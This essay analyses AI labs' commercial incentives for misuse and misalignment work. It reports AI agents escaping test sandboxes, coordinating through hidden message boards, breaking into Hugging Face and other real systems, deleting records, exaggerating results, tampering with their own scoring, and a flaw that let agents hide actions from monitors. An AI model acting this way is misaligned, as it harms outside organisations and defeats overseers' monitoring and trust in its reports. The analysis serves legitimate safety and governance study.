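*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an online review of the system card, defends the limits but not the secrecy. It argues that Anthropic can legitimately refuse to help anyone else build frontier models, even if its motives are partly commercial and partly about safety. That seems right as a matter of business. But a legitimate commercial policy isn't automatically a safety policy, and Anthropic listed the limits among the safeguards that made Fable safe to release.

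One way to separate the motives is to look at which developers the limits covered. If Anthropic was only concerned about careless developers, it could have exempted labs that had published tests and safeguards as strict as its own. The stated policy had no such exemption, although one would have been hard to manage within days of a launch. Another check, based on Howard's objection, is whether Anthropic slows its own use of the model for AI research when the risks are similar. A lab that really thought faster AI research was too dangerous would have some reason to restrain itself. It could reply that its safeguards are better than its rivals', but outsiders would want somebody else to confirm that.

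Keeping the limits secret created its own safety problem. Suppose a researcher at another lab asks Fable to help test a new way of catching deceptive models, and the classifier mistakes this for work on building a stronger model. Fable gives a subtly worse answer, the experiment fails, and the researcher concludes that the method doesn't work. If Fable had openly refused, she would have used another model. The hidden limits also produced something very like sandbagging, except that the company caused it rather than the model. This is awkward for a safety-minded lab that has taught people to expect honest effort from its model.

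After the apology, Anthropic changed its rules to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and show the user a notice every time. Willison, who reproduces the new rules, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. The notice makes the policy much less objectionable, since a rival or researcher who sees it can go elsewhere, but the policy still protects Anthropic's business at least as clearly as it protects the public.

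Anthropic's four new groups of classifiers for Fable covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and frontier AI development. Only the first two mainly stop people from harming others. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to models with weaker safeguards, but it also lets a competitor copy an expensive product cheaply. A lab that reported one total for "safeguards" would therefore combine spending on misuse with spending to protect its own sales. Outsiders would need separate figures to judge how much the lab spends on safety.

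### Real attacks and selfish motives

People do misuse these models, and that is the best reply to the charge that misuse work is only for show. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to spy on organisations, and it attributed the operation to the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that they were testing defences for a security company, then had it do most of the work of trying to break into about 30 targets. They succeeded in a few cases. Claude also exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

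The report is good evidence that monitoring can catch a serious attack that refusal training missed. But Anthropic was the main source for its own success, and some security researchers complained that it hadn't published the technical traces needed to check its account, though a company may have good reasons to keep some traces secret. Such an account also makes the model look powerful and the company look vigilant. That doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to want confirmation from the victims or a government.

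Other cases depend less on the lab's own account. Cybersecurity researchers cited in the article that quoted Khlaaf said that, by early 2026, people had used Claude to steal Mexican government data, in fraud schemes and in attempts to create malware. The theft is hard to dismiss as marketing because Anthropic failed to prevent it, which reflects badly on its safeguards. The evidence about Grok's sexualised images is even stronger, since reporters could reproduce the problem themselves.

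These cases show that there are attackers to stop, but not how many attacks the safeguards prevented. A criminal who gives up after a refusal seldom leaves a public record, and one who switches to an open model may do the same damage. To estimate the benefit, investigators would need to track banned attackers and see how many found another tool, how long it took them and whether the new tool worked as well.

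A selfish motive doesn't make a safeguard less effective. If a lab blocks a ransomware attack on a hospital only because it fears a scandal, the hospital's computers still keep working. Scholl conceded the same about hotels and their towels. Showing that a safeguard helps a lab's reputation therefore doesn't show whether it works.

Motive matters more for predicting what the lab will do next. A hotel that reuses towels to save money might start washing them every day if water became free. Similarly, a lab that blocks malware mainly to avoid blame may lose interest in doing so once attackers learn to hide which model they used.

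## Do the same incentives now reach work on misaligned models?

The same incentives now reach some work on misaligned models. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers during tests that should have stayed on practice systems. The break-ins embarrassed both companies and interrupted their work, which gave them a reason to fund misalignment work without relying on guesses about a distant catastrophe. That reason is strong for monitoring and containing agents, weaker for finding out why they misbehave, and weakest for studying models that might hide their aims, because no lab has reported losing money to such a model.

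Labs also had a head start, because some of the tools they had bought against criminals work on agents too.

### Tools that stop criminals and agents

Shah and colleagues treat monitoring and access control as a second line of defence against misalignment, for when training and oversight fail to produce a model that behaves as intended. They also list both as measures against misuse, so a lab that already monitors for misuse has part of that second line in place.

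Ordinary security work also applies to misaligned models. If a hospital's software agent starts copying patient records to an outside server, the security staff can cancel its password and use the logs to work out what it copied, just as they would if someone had stolen a password.

Anthropic tested this by running its safeguards on records of its own break-ins. The classifiers it had built to stop people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Another set, which blocks dangerous actions by its programming assistant, would have blocked two. The safeguards may do worse on new incidents, since these were known cases.

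These classifiers were built to prevent misuse and could have stopped the agents, but none was running when the agents did their damage. The damage happened during misuse testing, when a lab has to turn the safeguards off to learn what a model could do for a criminal.

The tools also have limits that better coverage won't fix. A filter for weapons questions doesn't show what a model's aims are. A model could refuse every question about nerve agents and still lie to its developer about having run a safety test. Trusted access has a similar gap because it checks only whether the customer is honest. Anthropic's testing partner was not trying to attack anyone, so a stricter background check would have changed nothing.

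Shutting down a misbehaving agent also differs from banning a user. A ban removes one fraudster, but an agent is one of many running copies of a model, and the others have the same tendencies. The closest OpenAI came to a ban was quarantining the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. This stopped every copy of that model, but agents running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also reproduced one of the attacks.

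Incident response also carried over badly to misaligned models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal software service since May. When their activity crashed the service in early July, the security team removed exposed passwords, blocked a known flaw and rebuilt the service, which would be reasonable after an ordinary intrusion. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Another team had noticed some of the messages in late May. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

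Monitors also need changes before a lab can use them in training. If a model scores better when a monitor misses something, training may teach the model to evade the monitor. Anthropic had to modify one of its new classifiers for this reason. Another of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the company's worst incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

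### What the agents did

The Hugging Face break-in began with a very hard hacking test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, to find flaws in practice software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those tasks shared discoveries through the message board, got onto the internet and looked for answers. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

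These agents were trying to cheat, but it didn't help them. Most already had the correct answer, but some had read that the grader also checked how an agent found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Other agents read the message board and declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Its testing partner told Claude in prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted some records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised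 that they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, the model usually continued, so Anthropic may have been lucky that it stopped the first time.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it couldn't abort its task. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

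In September, an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a configuration error and queried a public chatbot. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

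### What the labs gave up

Both labs stopped profitable or urgent work in 2026 to deal with these problems. However, the July disclosures explain only some of it.

| What the lab did | Lab | Did the incidents disclosed in July cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in April | Anthropic | No, it began earlier |
| Froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April | Anthropic | No, it began earlier |
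| Paused training of models meant for release for two weeks in the summer | OpenAI | Partly, but Astra's hacking ability was another reason |
| Paused riskier training for several weeks | Anthropic | Yes |
| Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October | OpenAI | Not directly, a new escape in September did |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | OpenAI | Not directly, the model did badly on alignment tests |
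| Delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic says it didn't |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the 150 engineers belonged to a drive that began in early April, so their work was not a response to the break-ins. The company's product teams also paused most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic wanted protection against both outside attackers who might try to steal Mythos and its own growing number of agents, so not all of the drive's cost can be attributed to misalignment.

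The pauses may have cost more than reassigning the staff. To use invented figures, suppose a six-week delay holds back a model that would earn $10M a day in profit. The company loses or postpones $420M. Moving 150 engineers for three months costs about $19M if each one costs the company $500,000 a year. A project that makes agents behave better could pass the budget rule, because lowering the yearly chance of such a delay by five percentage points would be worth $21M a year.

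Before 2026, the financial case for misalignment work rested mostly on a tiny, disputed chance of losing the whole company. Now managers can also cite medium-sized losses that have happened more than once. These losses help justify funding a team that prevents break-ins, because a finance department can count break-ins. They help little with funding a team that tries to prevent the larger catastrophe, because a year without break-ins wouldn't show that its work had succeeded.

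Competition also affects these incentives. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other labs had comparable standards. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a clear lead, and he urged Anthropic to hold back its next large models in return. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could ease the competitive pressure.

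### Has misalignment caught up with misuse?

Misalignment now has some version of each incentive that labs had to work on misuse: visible failures, companies to blame for them, products held back until safeguards were ready, and regulators asking questions.

The failures are visible. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of the risk report Anthropic published in August led with the company raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web thought the report's most serious disclosure was an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards against biological weapons. If its account of the coverage is right, misalignment can now attract more attention than a failed misuse safeguard.

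But the public mostly learned of the break-ins because companies disclosed them, and companies can only disclose the ones they notice. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The January case surfaced only in August because the first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

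OpenAI's report on the break-in showed that the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better monitoring might have prevented the scandal, which is a good reason to fund monitoring. Less monitoring wouldn't have kept the break-in secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

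Responsibility for these break-ins is easier to assign than for most misuse. When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the lab can point to that person. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it had no criminal to point to. Anthropic could at least point to its partner's configuration mistake, and in July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that reading because it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about believing the targets were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing and were reckless about harm.

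That correction went against Anthropic's immediate interest, because a reckless model alarms customers more than a configuration mistake does. It also changes who gets the money. If the cause was an open connection, the security team needs a bigger budget, but if the model was reckless, the people who train it need one too.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a product delayed by misalignment. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Sam Altman treated the delay as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users.

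If Altman is right, this kind of misalignment work pays for itself. Customers don't want an assistant that claims to have run a test it skipped, or uses an outside service without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem from earlier in the year, when a model for long tasks took unwanted actions while staff were using it. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. In both cases, the company needed alignment work before it could use or sell something as it wanted. However, customers can complain only about behaviour they notice, so they give a lab little reason to check whether a model that usually behaves well would misbehave if it had an unusual opportunity.

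Pressure from officials has been milder. Rep. Casar's office objected in its letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Such criticism may embarrass a lab into better monitoring, but a congressional letter can't stop it from selling a model. The agents' break-ins did more known harm than the jailbreak behind the order that took Fable 5 off the market, but no comparable order followed them.

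### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a rule that could do for misalignment what capability thresholds did for misuse. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets.

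Ideally the document would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, while the model is still learning, but concedes that it can't yet make a case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Suppose a team wants to start a two-month training run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes what OpenAI's guidelines would require:

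1. The team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody responds to a priority alarm in time during the run, training pauses automatically.
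5. If the model seriously misbehaves, researchers investigate the cause, and the company publishes what they found.

The guidelines would also hold the run's senior leader responsible for the case in performance reviews. That could matter a lot for budgets, because someone whose promotion depends on starting a run on time has a reason to ask the alignment researchers what they need.

A weak version of the rule would change much less. OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes, and they also want the model finished. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how a lab uses or sells the finished model. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If a senior reviewer blocked an expensive run, that would show that the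 vetoes are real.

Outside reviewers could make the cases more credible if they get enough access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face break-in. The first message between agents dates from 12 May. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows staff to share confidential information.

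### Containing agents or understanding them?

A safety case can rest on containment as well as on alignment. A lab can show that its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which a model works, withstood a month of attempted escapes. Showing that a model wouldn't try to escape is much harder, because the model may recognise the test. Critics can therefore reasonably worry that the new money will go to better containment and won't improve our understanding of the models' aims.

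OpenAI's practices partly support this. Its monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In November, the company said it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. It has also cut off its most advanced training from the live internet.

Containment can even delay alignment research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August many of OpenAI's research jobs had to stay paused until staff moved them to safer systems. OpenAI sensibly prioritized safety and alignment work, which suggests some of it had been paused too.

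The case for containment is still a good one. A lab that needs to run a dangerous model this month can't wait for a theory of its goals. The expected number of serious escapes in a year is roughly

E = N × t × s × m

Here N is the number of tasks that agents do, t is the share in which an agent tries to escape, s is the chance that the sandbox fails, and m is the chance that the monitors miss the escape. Suppose agents do a million tasks a year and try to escape in one out of every thousand, the sandbox fails once in a hundred attempts, and the monitors miss one escape in twenty. Agents would then make 1,000 attempts a year and escape ten times, with an average of 0.5 escapes going undetected. Making the monitors ten times less likely to miss an escape reduces this to 0.05, and so does making agents ten times less likely to try.

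A lab that looks only at this year's total will fund whichever improvement costs less, and it can usually demonstrate better monitoring sooner. But that total is calculated as if the sandbox and the monitors fail independently and at fixed rates, and a more capable model may be better at defeating both. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. In October, METR and Redwood reported a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked the repairs. An agent with no tendency to escape remains safer even when the sandbox is weaker than expected.

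Containment also becomes less practical once a lab sells the model, because an AI travel agent, for example, needs internet access to book a flight. OpenAI accepts that alignment and the controls around a model matter more as the model gets wider access. A lab that wants to sell agents for serious work therefore has a commercial reason to improve their behaviour, beyond any concern about catastrophe.

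Some money did go towards understanding causes. OpenAI examined its training records and found that the research model had increasingly probed the limits of its environment and been rewarded for it. OpenAI now trains models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Anthropic's April freeze had a similar purpose. Staff flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating, and restored them only after repairs.

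Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks with such faults to see what it would learn. In simulations, the trained model attacked systems outside its sandbox, tampered with its own scoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several models that Anthropic sells. The experiment created a model organism of misalignment, a kind of research for which Delaney and colleagues found almost no incentive in 2024. Anthropic had done such work before, so the experiment doesn't show that its incentives changed, but preventing another break-in is now an obvious business reason to do more.

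The results so far would be hard to use to justify funding to a finance department. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find a single cause. It does have signs of progress. In a simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

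Even this research is mostly about models that go too far in doing what someone asked. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did start gathering access and login details for the group's benefit, but they began by trying to pass a test. So researchers who study models that might hide a long-term aim of their own still have no comparable incident to show the people who set their budget.
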